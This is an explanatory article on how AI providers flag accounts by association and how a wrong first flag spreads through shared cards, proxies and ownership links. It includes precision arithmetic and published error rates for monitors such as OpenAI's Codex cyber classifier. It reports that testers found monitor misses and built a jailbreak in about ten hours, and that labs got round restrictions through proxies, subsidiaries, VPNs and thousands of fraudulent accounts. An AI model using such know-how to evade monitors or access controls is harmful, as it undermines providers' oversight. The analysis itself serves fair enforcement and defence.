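# Error compounding when AI users and models are flagged by association

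## What flagging by association is

Flagging by association means marking an account, an organisation, an AI model or a software agent as suspect because it is connected to something a provider has already marked. Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), use it alongside the more familiar practice of penalising accounts for their own requests. A flag is a note in the provider's records that an item may break the rules. The consequences vary. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, limit, suspend or end the user's access.

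Error compounding occurs when the first flag is wrong, or the connection means little, and the mistake spreads to every item the provider flags by association, and then to whatever the provider flags from those.

### An example chain

Suppose a provider's classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and suspect, flags a request for code that searches a company network for unprotected machines. The provider flags the account that sent the request, then flags three more accounts because billing records show that the same card pays for them. One of the three uses an email address at a small engineering firm, and the provider suspends the whole firm, where forty employees have accounts.

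A classifier can misjudge a request because it sees the wording but not the purpose. Security staff routinely search their own networks for unprotected machines, and they phrase their requests much as an intruder would. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so its trained reviewers read flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This review removes some errors, but a reviewer who cannot tell whose network it is will still have to guess.

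The next error is misidentifying who sent the request. People share logins, and thieves steal them. OpenAI forbids shared accounts partly because several users on one login raise the risk of violations. On its help page about deactivated accounts, it asks people who appeal for the dates of any suspected compromise and for details of card charges they do not recognise. Some accounts also carry other people's traffic by design. Model routers and gateways are businesses that pass their customers' requests on to an AI provider, so thousands of users may appear to the provider as one account. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), OpenAI began to require a review of such platforms on 20 November 2026 and expects them to look into suspected violations themselves.

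When a provider uses a payment card to link one account to others, it has to assume that people who share a card share a purpose. Often they belong to the same household, or to a team whose bookkeeper puts everyone's subscriptions on one card. If a thief pays with a stolen card, the thief's account and the victim's own account have a card in common, and the two look like partners in the billing records. The match can also be false if the provider compares only the last four digits. Four digits allow 10,000 combinations, so among a million cards about a hundred will have any given last four. OpenAI's appeal page also asks for the card's brand, the issuing bank and the billing postcode, which narrows the match considerably.

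Extending the flag to the organisation requires the further assumption that one account's conduct is the firm's conduct. In this example, that account has only shared a card, yet forty people lose access over a request that none of them sent or saw.

The later steps would not expose a mistake in the earlier ones. The card match holds whether or not the first flag was right, and the email address does belong to the firm, so a clerk who checked only those two records would find no error.

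### Terms and counts

A *seed flag* is the first flag, which a provider places on an account, model or other item because of its own conduct or properties. An *association flag* is one the provider places on an item because of its link to another flagged item. In the example, the account that sent the request has a seed flag, while the three other accounts on the card, the firm and its employees have association flags. A *link* is any recorded connection between two items, such as a shared card, a network address, an employer or, for an AI model, the parent model from which developers built it. Each step along a link is a *hop*. The other accounts on the card are one hop from the account that sent the request, the firm is two hops away, and the remaining employees are three.

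Three more terms describe how good a test is, and they are easiest to understand with counts. In this invented example, a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are actually in violation. Its test flags 900 of those, along with 1% of the innocent accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In violation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

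The *base rate*, written p, is the share of all items that are truly in violation, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent items that the test flags, here 990 out of 99,000, also 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly in violation, here 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%. People often confuse the last two. In this example, the test flags only 1% of innocent items, but more than half of the items it flags are innocent, because innocent items outnumber violating ones 99 to 1.

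Suppose each of the 1,890 flagged accounts shares a card with two accounts that the test passed, with no overlaps, and the provider follows one hop. A rule that flags every account on a shared card adds 3,780 association flags, 1,980 of them from innocent seeds. Only about one in a thousand of the accounts that the test passes is in violation (100 of 98,110), and sharing a card with an innocent person doesn't make a violation more likely. Nearly all of the 1,980 flags are therefore mistakes. How many of the other 1,800 are correct depends on how strongly a shared card indicates a violation, which is not in the table.

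### When the link is the breach

In the cases described so far, a link to another account is evidence that raises the probability that the linked account has committed a violation. Under some rules, the link itself is the violation.

The plainest example is an ownership rule that Anthropic announced in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). It barred organisations whose owners are subject to control from a jurisdiction where Anthropic does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. Companies from barred regions had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, and Anthropic argued that their home governments can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the individuals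 at the company would prefer. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who works on the AI industry, told the news agency AFP that this was the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company (TRT World, *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*).

This rule applies whatever the firm does. A Singapore travel agency with a 70% Chinese corporate owner would break it by using the service to translate hotel menus. Anthropic (2026) says users can lose access for violating either its usage policy or its supported regions policy, so people can face the same penalty for where they are or who owns their company as for what they do.

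The ownership rule is part of a wider policy on supported regions. According to *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), by the independent Russian news site Meduza, the policy excludes people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, those companies' employees even when they work abroad, and companies in which people or organisations from such regions hold a controlling stake. The rule had been in place since 2025, but some Russian outlets presented it as a new ban in November 2026, just before an updated usage policy took effect. Meduza compared the May and November versions of Anthropic's supported-regions page and found them identical, and Anthropic called the update a clarification.

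A rule of this type also has a fixed limit, covering an employee of a Russian company but not the employee's spouse. Evidence has no such limit, since there is always another card or network address to follow. This is the main reason errors compound mostly through links used as evidence.

The main difficulty in applying an ownership rule is finding out who owns whom, and Anthropic's 2025 statement gives no method for checking. Suppose a Chinese company holds 60% of a holding company, which holds 60% of a software firm. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company a 36% interest in the firm, which is under the threshold, but it controls the firm through a majority at each level. The rule's general wording about control seems to cover this case, but a clerk who works from percentages could clear the firm. The ownership record for each layer may also be out of date, and firms that want to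 stay hidden will not help correct it. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, companies including Ant Financial and ByteDance allegedly reached Claude through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. When the ownership record is missing, a provider that wants to enforce the rule has to infer ownership by weighing other evidence.

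Passports show how easily the two uses of a link are confused. Meduza's list of grounds does not include nationality, so holding a Russian or Chinese passport breaks no rule. The passport is at most evidence of where the holder lives or works, and poor evidence if the holder has emigrated. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports that some holders of Russian passports said Anthropic blocked them as soon as they uploaded the document. Some of those who appealed without success said they live in countries where Claude is available, while other users passed the same check with a Russian driving licence. Chinese passport holders described equally uneven results in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). One passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after another on 12 November, while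 others kept using Claude as before.

These accounts come from users' own posts, and people who lose an account post more than people who keep one. Still, some users kept their access, which is evidence against a simple ban on nationality. The mixed outcomes are consistent with a process that treats the passport as one sign among several, but equally with one that makes a fair number of mistakes. Anthropic has not explained individual cases.

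The threshold for action also matters, and Anthropic has described its own in two ways. Its usage policy allows Anthropic to take measures against users it suspects, while its enforcement page describes what it may do when it learns that a user has broken a rule. A shared card or a foreign passport can easily support a suspicion, but Anthropic would need much more evidence to say it had learned that a user broke a rule.

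### Why providers follow links anyway

A provider that judged every account only on its own conduct would avoid these mistakes but make others. The simplest reason to follow links is that banned people come back, since a ban applies to an account and a new one takes minutes to open. OpenAI says that when it finds an offence serious enough for a ban, it may also ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Few people would object to this in principle, because the target is the person. But a provider seldom knows for certain that two accounts belong to one person. It infers this from links, and a card shared by a household can mislead it here just as it did in the example.

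The other reason for flagging by association is that some coordinated groups spread their work over so many accounts that no single one looks bad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rival laboratories that were copying Claude's abilities this way. In its example, a request for help with data analysis looks harmless until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

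Political influence operations are similar. In August 2026 OpenAI banned what it called a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it said belonged to a pro-Russian operation promoting a think tank, the International Burke Institute (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A single social media post praising a think tank is unremarkable, and the offence lies largely in the coordination. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) puts its rules on such campaigns in one section, which covers attempts to hide who is behind a message and to amplify it through fake accounts. A provider has to examine these accounts as a group, because it would miss the coordination if it checked them one by one. But an account can share a payment card or network address with the group without belonging to it, because these links are only signs of the coordination that breaks the rule.

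An investigation may even start with a lead from another company. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes how OpenAI, after a lead from Meta, banned a set of accounts that it tied to an influence operation of Chinese origin. Sharing leads lets companies catch operations that none of them could fully see alone. But a company that receives a lead can repeat the sender's mistake unless it checks the accounts' conduct for itself.

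### Two opposite errors

A provider can spread a flag too far and punish people who are only connected to a violator, or it can fail to spread a flag and leave a violator in place. In the example, suspending the engineering firm goes too far if its staff had nothing to do with the request. If the person who sent it owned all four accounts on the card, stopping at the first account would not have gone far enough. The second kind of error can be grave. OpenAI found a banned user's second ChatGPT account only after Canadian police had named that user as the killer of eight people, according to Briefly's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

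For a fixed kind of link, reducing one error generally increases the other. But a provider that relies on links that are easy to change may make both errors at once. A person who expects a ban gets a new card first, while a bookkeeper has no reason to, so the provider may suspend the bookkeeper's colleagues while the person it wanted continues under another name.

Outsiders can't measure either error well. EconoTimes reported that, by 12 November 2026, Anthropic had released no total for its identity checks or for the account closures that followed. The Russian business daily Vedomosti gave a rough indication of how much a provider can miss in *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026). It calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that customers whom the company later judged to be violators had paid it between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion from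 January to September 2026, or 5–7% of its revenue. These customers were all over the world and, if Anthropic judged them correctly, had been paying while in breach. The total also includes any customers Anthropic flagged by mistake.

The article also reports an estimate by Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI that about nine in ten active accounts of users from Russia had been restricted in some way, and that fewer than 5% of those asked to prove their identity had succeeded. Most of those restrictions may be correct, because using Claude from inside Russia breaks the rule on location. The wrong ones would be among Russians who live and work elsewhere, and nobody has published a count of them.

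## How reliable the first flag is

Any doubt about a seed flag also applies to the association flags based on it. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, where 1% were in violation, just over half of the flagged accounts were innocent. When violations are much rarer, nearly all the flags from an equally good test can be false alarms.

### Calculating precision

Suppose one account in 10,000 violates the rules, and a test flags 90% of violating accounts and 0.5% of innocent ones. Among a million accounts there are 100 violators, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 flagged accounts are violators, so the test's precision is about 1.8%. A provider that used all the flagged accounts as seeds would start from an innocent account about 98 times out of 100.

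The same calculation works for any test. Call the detection rate d (engineers usually say recall), the false positive rate f and the base rate p, as before. The share of all accounts that are both violating and flagged is d × p, and the share that are innocent and flagged is f × (1 − p). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (d × p) / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. It implies that catching more violators does little for precision when violations are rare. If the test in the example caught all 100 violators, precision would rise only to 2.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise precision to about 15%.

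A second test can make the flag much more reliable, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table shows the accounts, out of the million, that fail both tests.

| Second test | Violators left | Innocent accounts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Equally good and fully independent | 81 | 25 | 76% |
| Wrong about half of the same innocent accounts | 81 | 2,500 | 3.1% |
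| Repeats the first test's results | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Two tests are independent here if an innocent account that fails the first is no more likely than any other innocent account to fail the second, and likewise for violators. Two classifiers run on the same text are unlikely to be independent, because a phrase that causes an error in one will often cause an error in the other. A check for proof that a client hired the user to test its network would come much closer, since it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

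### From flagged requests to flagged accounts

The example so far assumes that the account is tested directly. Misuse classifiers generally test requests and responses, and the provider then has to judge the account from those results.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests. If its errors are independent, an innocent account that sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). The chance is about 10% at 100 requests, and at 10,000 a flag is almost certain. People who use coding agents can reach these numbers quickly, because an agent may send a new request for each step of a task.

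Judging each request separately would avoid the build-up of errors, but it would also miss attacks made up of many unremarkable steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, the most serious cyber risks are best assessed as whole operations or campaigns. OpenAI therefore tracks each account's risk over time, using strikes and possible referral for expert review.

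Requiring several flags before acting protects heavy users well if the classifier's errors are independent. At an average false alarm rate of 0.1% per request, only about 0.4% of innocent accounts that send 1,000 requests would collect five or more flags. But false alarms tend to cluster on particular people. Suppose the same average comes entirely from the 1% of accounts whose owners do security work, and the classifier flags a tenth of their requests. Each of those accounts would collect about 100 flags, so practically all of them would reach a threshold of five, or even fifty. To someone looking at one of these accounts, the flags would look like a pattern of abuse, even though the classifier had repeated the same mistake.

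Security researchers are the clearest case of users who may be flagged by mistake, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" (an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) could equally come from an attacker. Other programmers have the same problem. In a personal blog post, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) collected complaints from the public site where users report problems with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The work that set off the safeguards included login systems, network protocols and browser cookies. One person reported being flagged in April 2026 while reorganising user interface code, despite making no security-related requests. These complaints show which kinds of work the classifier misjudges, but not how often it does so.

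A provider could judge an account by its proportion of flagged requests instead of the number. That would help the heavy user with one flag in 1,000 requests, but not the security researcher, whose proportion is high. It would also let an attacker hide by mixing harmful requests with many harmless ones.

### How Codex flags restrict accounts

The safeguards on Codex show how a flag on a request can become a restriction on a person. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

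A two-stage monitor checks the conversations. A fast classifier picks out material about cybersecurity, with its threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A slower reasoning model then sorts that material by risk. The two most important categories are harmful actions, such as stealing passwords from someone else's system, and high-risk dual-use work, such as complex exploitation techniques or large-scale scanning, which both defenders and attackers do. Based on the results, OpenAI can send requests to a less capable model, record a risk signal against the account, or investigate further.

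At first, a flag usually led to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, the company rerouted high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. The page acknowledges that the monitors may occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to cybersecurity, and asks users to report mistakes. Account holders could regain the newer model by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which people who do security work verify their identity. According to Vaughan, after repeated flags OpenAI reroutes everything an account sends until its owner joins the programme or the restriction lifts.

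Some users noticed only that the service had got worse. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber who had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February found it much slower that afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging, and the log listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered. The subscriber later wrote that the rerouting had returned even after identity verification. The log is good evidence of rerouting, but it doesn't show what triggered the rerouting or whether the flag was a mistake.

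Some of that month's flags may have come from a software bug rather than the classifier's ordinary errors. Users discussing the rerouting said that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag people for cyber abuse, and that the company appeared to have fixed it. Such a bug defeats any rule that counts flags, because it can flag the same innocent account several times within hours.

Notices to users matter because people can't report a mistake they don't know about. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it was adding messages about rerouting to all its Codex products. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic had the same problem in June with Claude Fable 5. The company had been silently moving some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model, and it made the switch visible after researchers complained. A provider that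 reroutes people silently will receive fewer complaints, and could conclude from this that its classifier is accurate.

OpenAI also said in *Cyber Safety* that it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases, but it still uses some account-level checks. According to its help page for GPT-5.6, a later model, an account that has recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems identify as potentially risky can face extra checks on every request, whatever the subject. The checks are temporary, but new activity of the same kind extends them, so someone who does security testing for a living may never be free of them. The page also says that, once the model reached ChatGPT, activity in Codex could affect requests in ChatGPT and vice versa.

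The same page states that a safety notice does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. Another team could easily miss that distinction if it later sees only a record that the account has "multiple flags".

OpenAI's rules are stricter for businesses that build on its models through its API. Under its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a business's access to a model once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business labels its end users individually, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access.

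A sensitive classifier is a reasonable choice for triggering extra checks or a switch to a weaker model. A wrongly flagged user waits longer or gets a worse answer, while a missed attack might do serious damage. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. The same flag may be far too unreliable to use as a seed for flagging others by association, because people who never sent the request may then lose access as well.

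### Published error rates

Judging how weak the first flag is requires figures that providers rarely give in a usable form. Besides the sources already described, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a detection rate for biology prompts, and Logan Kelly gives completion rates for cybersecurity prompts on the blog of the software vendor Waxell. The table shows what each figure counts.

| Safeguard | Published figure | Unit | Measured on | Source |
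|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cyber monitor, prompts | 77.8% detection, 37.1% precision | User prompt | Deliberately difficult test set | OpenAI |
| Codex cyber monitor, responses | 88.8% detection, 24.1% precision | Model response | Deliberately difficult test set | OpenAI |
| Codex rerouting | "Very small portion" affected | Traffic | Expected live use | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 biology safeguards | 93.5% detection | Prompt | Key prompts from hired testers | OpenAI |
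| Fable 5 limits on AI development | "Vast majority" unaffected | Coding and machine-learning work | Anthropic's general statement | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Cyber safeguards at four combinations of model and access level | 1.5%, 2.0%, 57.3% and 95.0% completed | Prompt | One set of cyber prompts | Kelly |

None of these figures is a false positive rate on live traffic, and none is measured per account. The Codex precision figures come closest to what a provider would need. In the test, 63% of the prompts and 76% of the responses that the monitor flagged were false alarms. OpenAI built the test from attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and from borderline cases, which cybersecurity experts labelled by hand.

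Precision on live traffic could be higher or lower than in the test. Ordinary requests are easier to judge than borderline ones, which should reduce false alarms. But dangerous requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in the test, which by Bayes' rule lowers precision. An outsider also can't work out the false positive rate without knowing what share of the test prompts truly belonged to the risky categories. If a fifth did, the monitor flagged about 33% of the rest, and if a twentieth did, it flagged about 7%.

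The flags are also weaker evidence of a violation than OpenAI's precision figures suggest, because the monitor is meant to detect high-risk dual-use work as well as harmful actions. OpenAI lets logged-in users do dual-use work by default, subject to monitoring. A flag on a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, could therefore count as correct even though the tester broke no rule.

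Kelly's completion rates also need careful interpretation. The system may refuse a prompt at one access level and complete it at another, so two accounts that send identical requests can end up with different records. A low completion rate would measure false positives only if all the prompts were legitimate.

Even the exact share of traffic wrongly flagged would not show how many people were affected. *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) gives the number of users in March 2026. Purely for illustration, if every user sent 1,000 requests and OpenAI wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, "a very small portion" of traffic, there would be 1.6 million wrong flags. If these were spread randomly across users, about a million people would receive at least one. If they all fell on people who do security work, and those people were 1% of users, 16,000 people would receive about 100 each.

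Precision also falls when skilled attackers avoid detection. Testers OpenAI engaged to attack the Codex monitor found 132 cases that it should have blocked but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took about ten hours to develop a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the safeguards. When the testers could retry, it worked on much of a set of prohibited cyber requests. Honest security researchers have no reason to use such tricks. If evasion halved the detection rate in the opening example, from 90% to 45%, innocent accounts would still produce about 5,000 flags, and precision would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%.

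### Before a flag becomes a seed

A provider, unlike outsiders, can measure the precision of its flags by properly investigating a random sample of flagged accounts and counting how many were in violation. With 200 accounts and a true precision near 50%, the estimate would usually be within seven percentage points of the true value. The sample has to come from live traffic, and it has to consist of accounts because the provider would use accounts as seeds. Separate samples for security professionals and other users would be worth the extra work, since a respectable average could hide very low precision for one group.

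The age of a flag matters too. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period for API restrictions, and the extra checks on GPT-5.6 also lapse. If the flag stayed in the records as a seed, it could keep harming linked accounts after the original user had regained full access. Old flags may also reflect rules or software that the provider has since changed. OpenAI noted that it updated the monitor's settings and policies after some of its tests began. If every flag had a date and a classifier version, a provider could withdraw all the flags from a faulty release instead of investigating accounts one by one. The date would also show whether a flag on a stolen account came from the period of the theft.

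The record should also show whether a person confirmed the flag and what evidence that person had. For Codex, OpenAI uses automated analysis and adds manual review for certain high-risk cases, so a flag alone doesn't show that a person has reviewed it. A reviewer who sees only the text that misled the classifier may well make the same mistake, in which case the review would add little more than the repeated test in the first table. Asking the user for proof of permission to test a system brings in new evidence. Even with a fully independent check as good as the one in that table, about one seed in four would be an innocent account.

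Users sometimes lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. In November 2026, OpenAI said on its troubleshooting page for Daybreak, the current name of its Trusted Access programme, that some users had lost access because of a technical issue in its verification process. OpenAI apologised and asked them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval. An investigator who saw only that these users had lost their trusted status could easily mistake the loss for a sign of misuse.

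## What a single link proves

When a provider has confirmed that an account broke the rules, it still doesn't know how strongly a shared card or network address implicates another account. Some links are close to proof and others are almost worthless, but the provider can measure how strong they are.

### Measuring a link

The provider starts with accounts it has confirmed as violators by investigating their own conduct. It then picks one type of link, such as a shared payment card, and lists every other account linked to a violator in that way. It investigates a random sample from the list, and the share of the sample found in violation is an estimate of the link's precision.

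Reviewers have to judge each account on evidence unrelated to the link, such as what its owner asked the model to do. If a reviewer knows that an account shares a card with a hacker and holds that against the account, the link will look stronger than it is. The provider can prevent this by mixing in accounts without the link and not telling reviewers which are which.

The unlinked accounts also help to show how often reviewers go wrong. Suppose reviewers catch every real violation but also wrongly find one in 3% of innocent accounts. A link with a true precision of 2% will appear to have a precision of about 5%. That figure is less alarming when the provider compares it with the unlinked accounts, where reviewers will find violations in about 4% although only 1% are really in violation.

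The *likelihood ratio* shows how much the link adds. It is the number of times more common the link is among violators than among innocent accounts, so a ratio of 1 means that the link is no evidence. Precision doesn't show this, since some of the linked accounts would be in violation even if the link were uninformative. The ratio is easiest to calculate from odds, the number of violators for each innocent account. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before anyone looks at links are 1 to 99. Dividing the odds among linked accounts by these starting odds gives the likelihood ratio.

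In one invented case at that base rate, five accounts share a payment card. In a second, 2,000 accounts connect through a proxy, a server that forwards their traffic so that it all seems to come from one network address.

| | Shared card | Shared proxy address |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5 | 2,000 |
| In violation | 4 | 40 |
| Share in violation | 80% | 2% |
| Odds of violation | 4 to 1 | 1 to 49 |
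| Likelihood ratio | 396 | About 2 |
| Innocent accounts | 1 | 1,960 |

These figures count the account the provider started from, which makes the link look slightly stronger than it is. If that account is one of the four violators on the card, three of the other four accounts are violators, so the precision is 75% and the likelihood ratio is 297. For the proxy, the correction makes almost no difference. It matters most when only two accounts share a card, because counting the known violator would give a precision of at least 50% even if the other person were always innocent.

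A provider would catch 39 more violators by flagging everyone on the proxy, but only three more by flagging everyone on the card. A team that counted only the violators it caught would therefore prefer the proxy, even though it would also flag 1,960 innocent accounts.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the base rate. If one account in 10,000 across the service were in violation, a 2% violation rate among the proxy's users would mean a likelihood ratio of about 200. Using the proxy would then be strong evidence, worth combining with other evidence, but 98% of its users would still be innocent. A provider considering acting on the link alone should look at precision, the share of linked accounts that are in violation.

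A provider needs a large sample to measure a weak link. A random sample of 200 accounts from the proxy would contain about four violators, which would be consistent with a true share from about 0.5% to 5%. The provider could not tell whether proxy users were half as likely as other people to break the rules or five times as likely. A single card with five accounts is also weak evidence about other cards, so the sample has to cover many cards.

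### Hubs

The proxy is an example of a *hub*, an item linked to very many others. Hubs are misleading because nearly all of them are linked to at least one violator. If 1% of accounts are in violation and violators are spread randomly, an office network with 200 accounts has an 87% chance of including at least one violator, and an address with 2,000 accounts is practically certain to include one. A provider that treated every address used by a violator as suspect would eventually suspect every large office and university.

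Comparing the number of violators with the number expected by chance is more useful. About 20 of 2,000 ordinary accounts would be violators, so only about half of the 40 on the proxy need an explanation other than chance.

A hub can also distort the measured precision of a whole link type. Suppose 1,000 cards each link one confirmed violator to one other account, and 600 of those other accounts are in violation. A single corporate card links another violator to 1,000 colleagues, of whom 10 are in violation. The measured precision of card links is then about 31% (610 of 2,000 linked accounts), although it is 60% for the ordinary cards and 1% for the corporate card. The provider should therefore measure small and large groups separately.

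If it has too little data for that, it can use a rule of thumb, such as ignoring any address with more than, say, 50 accounts, or dividing a link's weight by the number of other accounts that share the card or address. Under the second rule, each of the other accounts on the five-person card gets a weight of 1/4, and each of the others on the proxy gets 1/1,999.

Both rules assume that large groups are mostly innocent, which is sometimes badly wrong. A criminal who runs thousands of accounts from one server would get the same discount as a university. An attacker who learned the cut-off could also hide behind a busy address. So before discounting a hub, a provider should find out what it is. It could start by checking who the address is registered to, and whether the accounts have separate payment details and opened at different times.

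### Comparing types of link

A provider has to measure each type of link on its own service, but the main innocent explanations are predictable.

| Link | Common innocent explanation | What makes it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | A household, an employer or a stolen card | Few accounts, with the full card details matching |
| Device | A family computer, a library or a resold phone | Use of both accounts within the same hour |
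| Network address | An office, a mobile network or a VPN | Few users, at the same time |
| Timing | Office hours or tasks scheduled for midnight | Irregular bursts that match repeatedly |
| Near-identical prompts | A public template, a coding tool or a class assignment | Large volumes on one narrow subject |
| Employer | Thousands of colleagues with unrelated jobs | The same small team, working on the same task |

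Matching timing is easy to overrate as evidence that two accounts are linked. Two accounts that send requests at midnight every day will match 30 times in a month, but if both owners chose midnight for a scheduled task, those 30 matches are one coincidence. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for accounts that start and stop together at odd, changing times.

Similar prompts are different because they concern what the accounts do. If the offence is collecting a model's answers in bulk, thousands of near-identical requests may be part of the offence. But many people don't write all the text that reaches the model. A coding tool may add the same long instructions to every user's request, and a provider that compared the complete text would find similar prompts from all the tool's customers.

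### Strong and weak identity links

Payment companies have long had to rank links this way. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system used by a large payment platform. The system distinguishes *hard links*, such as a shared phone number, email address, credit card, bank account or national identity number, from *soft links*, such as a shared device, browser cookie or network address. Hard links are supposed to show that two accounts belong to the same person or organisation, while soft links show only that they may be connected.

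The system starts with 90 days of data on 25 million accounts. It merges all accounts joined by hard links, which leaves 7.7 million "super-nodes", each meant to represent one owner. It then counts the soft links between these owners, so pairs that share more devices get a heavier connection. Another program places each owner on a kind of map, close to owners it shares soft links or neighbours with. The system finds dense groups on this map and passes them to human analysts, but doesn't close accounts itself.

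The method roughly doubled coverage compared with using hard links alone. Liu defines coverage as the share of known fraudulent accounts that end up in a detected group, so it doesn't include fraud the platform never discovered. The result is good evidence that fraudsters who avoid sharing cards and phone numbers still leave weaker traces.

The effect on innocent users is much less clear. Liu says that precision remained high but gives no figure for either method. Suppose hard links alone caught 1,000 fraudulent accounts at 90% precision, and the full system caught 2,000 at 80%. Both rates could fairly be called high, but the number of innocent accounts in the groups would rise from 111 to 500. Only 72% of the accounts that the soft links added would be fraudulent. A provider deciding whether to use a weaker link needs this figure, because the average for the whole system includes the easy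 cases.

Hard links can be wrong too. Liu acknowledges that family members may share a phone number and suggests giving hard links probabilities in future. Such errors matter because the system relies heavily on hard links. About 5.2 million of the 7.7 million owners (68%) have a single account. The other 19.8 million accounts, about four in five, were therefore each merged with at least one other. If 1% of those merges were mistaken, about 200,000 accounts would be attached to the wrong owner. A single bad link could attach an innocent person to a group as large as the biggest super-node, which contains 847 accounts.

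The soft links have the hub problem because the system counts each type of soft link between two accounts as one, so an address that thousands of people use adds as much as one that only two people use. Liu notes that public Wi-Fi can connect strangers, and that fraudsters in internet cafés or shared workplaces may blend in with legitimate users. Links do lose half their weight in about 69 days, which is sensible for network addresses because internet companies often reassign them to other customers.

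An AI provider could copy the distinction but not the strengths of the links. If it accepts email addresses without checking who owns them, a shared email domain is much weaker evidence than a national identity number that a payment company has verified.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest published examples of linked AI accounts involve *distillation*, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that produced more than 16 million exchanges.

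| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

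The average is about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Use was probably very uneven, but many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

Anthropic had to establish that the accounts were working together and that a particular laboratory was behind them. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing are good evidence of a common operator, but they don't identify the operator. Metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request, was more useful for that. A match with a named researcher at DeepSeek is much more specific evidence than a network address in the right city.

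When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary developers also rush to try new models, so the switch is weak evidence without the narrow, repetitive prompts. The match with MiniMax's product plans is stronger evidence, because unrelated customers would have no reason to follow those plans.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. It gave no error rate, and it didn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts it had examined individually. The case against the laboratories could be sound even if a few hundred accounts were included by mistake, because proving that a campaign took place doesn't prove that every account belonged to it.

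### The people behind the proxy

According to Anthropic, the laboratories got around its regional restrictions through commercial proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to detect.

Here the accounts belonged to the network, whereas each account in the invented 2,000-account proxy belonged to a separate user. If Anthropic identified the network's accounts correctly, closing all of them would be justified, and a rule that discounted every large group would have protected accounts that should have been closed. But the customers who sent requests through those accounts are different people from the operator, and the accounts' record is very weak evidence about any one customer.

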